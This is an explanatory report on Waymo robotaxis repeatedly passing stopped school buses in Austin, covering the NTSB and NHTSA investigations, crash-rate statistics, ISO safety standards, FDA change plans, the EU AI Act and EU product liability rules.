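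In early December the district tried to help Waymo collect data by lending it seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot, where the company recorded the buses for four hours with two of its cars. The district's head of transport, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Waymo would have needed time to turn the recordings into new software and test it, so those violations do not prove the recordings useless. Still, seven parked buses are a small sample, and a parking lot lacks the traffic, hills and low sun of a real bus route. If the main fault was in predicting how vehicles will move, recordings of light patterns would not have corrected it either.

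By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all after Waymo had updated every car. Waymo told the station that its performance had materially improved since the update.

### The wrong answer from a remote worker

Investigators have described the incident of 12 January in more detail than any other. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

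At 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, an Austin school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Several human drivers went past the bus. The car sent remote workers a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a worker in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

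The car had stopped correctly, and its software had passed a doubtful case to a worker, as an abstaining system should. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the software followed it, although it can reject advice. The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No" or what the worker's screen showed. It also has not said what the car's software had calculated about the lights, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the worker overrode a correct result or failed to correct a wrong one.

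Human drivers made the same mistake with no remote worker involved, and Waymo's cars account for a tiny share of the violations. Austin's cameras lead to more than 7,000 citations a year. Assistant police chief Travis Pickford told FOX 7 Austin that the comparison should consider repeat violations, since about 98% of people who receive a citation do not receive a second. A fleet is comparable to a single driver because all its cars run the same software, so a fault in one car is present in the others until the company corrects it.

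Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record on school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each kind of driver encountered a stopped school bus, and nobody has published those figures. Waymo says it is working to perform better than human drivers.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the 2025 correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The query is a request for answers that can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

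The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing. Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret, because the period after the correction was much longer. Waymo's cars drove very roughly 18 million miles between mid-September 2025, when the faulty software reached most of them, and 17 November. In February 2026 they were driving more than four million miles a week. At that rate, leaving out about 14 weeks of school holidays, they would have driven around 145 million miles in the following year, eight times as many. Even if the correction had cut incidents per mile by 80%, there would still have been 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 incidents after it for every one before.

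The figures therefore show that the correction did not solve the whole problem, but not whether it helped a good deal or hardly at all. Koopman wrote early in 2026 that two failed corrections had made it harder to trust a company that says a fault is fixed, and the query strengthens that complaint.

Nobody outside Waymo and the investigating agencies knows which part of the system failed in most of the incidents. Waymo's December 2025 explanation covers 12 citations, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by then. A remote worker's wrong answer at least partly explains the 12 January incident. In the others, the cars may have misread lights, mispredicted a bus's movements, or followed bad advice from remote workers. NHTSA says it still has to determine what caused the later incidents.

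Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026) also reports this statement in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If it is correct, Waymo's record is much better than it was the previous autumn, at least in Austin, where every bus has cameras. The lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement in other cities, because violations seldom lead to citations unless a camera records them. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

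### A good average and a bad failure

Peña told the Senate that Waymo's cars had been in ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities and on the same types of road. They had also been in five times fewer crashes that caused any injury, and 12 times fewer that injured a pedestrian. According to the letter to Senator Markey, the figure on serious injuries is based on 127 million miles.

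Waymo made these comparisons itself, although it used peer-reviewed methods. An analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re used insurance claims, which depend less on Waymo's judgement about which crashes to count. Over the first 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92% lower. Differences this large are unlikely to come from chance or from details of the method. There is much less evidence on deaths. Showing a death rate as low as the national one would take roughly 300 million miles without a fatality, and Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles in total by early 2026.

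Waymo's crash record cannot show whether its cars are safe around school buses, because illegally passing a bus does not count as a crash. Deaths near school buses are also too rare to reveal the risk. Vehicles other than the buses struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one death in about 900 billion miles. If Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous to these children as other traffic, we would still expect only 0.02 deaths in 200 million miles, so the company's average could look excellent even if this risk were unacceptably high.

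Koopman adds that if the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, different software drove the earlier miles, so the record from those miles did not predict it. Waymo's filing supports him, since it traces the fault to the August release. Still, the crash rate has stayed low through many software versions, so the record remains reasonable evidence about ordinary collisions.

People who accept both facts can disagree about what Waymo should have done in Austin. One reader of Koopman's article asked whether worse driving in a few rare situations is acceptable if the cars save lives overall. Keeping the cars off the road for eight hours of every school day would have put some passengers into cars with human drivers, who crash more often. But Koopman points out that Waymo had other options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online tracking of school buses to avoid the buses.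 Those measures would have kept most of the benefit, so the low average crash rate is not a good argument against them.

The Santa Monica collision was hard to avoid partly because the child, a nine-year-old girl, ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that its car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). She had minor injuries. A moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so by Waymo's figures the car hit her with about an eighth of the energy it had before braking. No network can detect a fully hidden child, but a car can drive more slowly where hidden children are likely. Federal investigators are still examining the case.

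### What standards and regulators require

Safety rules for cars used to focus on faults, such as a broken sensor or an error in the code, but in most of the cases described here, nothing was broken. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers should reduce the risk in the hazardous situations they know about and search for others through analysis, simulation and road tests. No method in the standard can find them all, so the company has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

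ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers the choice of training data, safety requirements for a trained network, and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must review after three years, not yet a full standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

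In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly through investigations and recalls. Peña asked Congress to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. States can add their own controls. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can now grant and revoke authorisations for driverless vehicles, under rules enforceable since 28 May 2026, according to the Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026). The violations in Austin began before those rules applied.

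The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek approval in advance for changes to a device's neural network. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

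A company may plan to retrain an X-ray classifier on images from more hospitals, provided that it still detects at least 90% of collapsed lungs. The new version could meet this requirement and still miss collapsed lungs that the old one detected. The company can detect these errors, called negative flips, only if it also compares the two versions case by case.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep automatic logs, state how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the mammography experiment measured. None of these duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws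 already cover. Cars are largely exempt because the EU regulates them through a separate vehicle approval system.

### Proving that a product was defective

When every layer of oversight fails and someone is hurt, the victim may have to prove what went wrong. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is difficult. Under fault-based liability, victims have to show that someone was negligent. Under product liability, they have to show instead that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Opacity makes it hard to trace an output to a cause, and unpredictability makes it hard to show that a different design would have avoided the harm. In the paper's cases, which include cleaning robots and delivery drones, experts would struggle to establish what went wrong even if the company handed over its documents, training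 data and logs.

The EU has since rewritten its product liability law, and the new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes three changes that matter for neural networks:

- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove the opposite.
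- A company remains responsible for defects that its own later software updates introduce.

Under such rules, a person hurt by a car that drove past a school bus might be able to shift the burden of proof to the company by showing that the bus's lights were flashing and that other cars with the same software had repeatedly passed buses in the same way. The person would not have to find the faulty calculation among millions of weights.

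The directive does not settle when a wrong output amounts to a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a classifier that is right on 95% of scans to be right on all of them. A manufacturer could argue that a network that makes fewer errors than doctors is not defective just because it misread one patient's scan. The patient could answer that a doctor would have found this particular tumour easily. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that existing scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer might say that nobody could have known the network would misread this image, and the victim might reply that it was known to misread some images. Courts have yet to decide such a case under the new rules.
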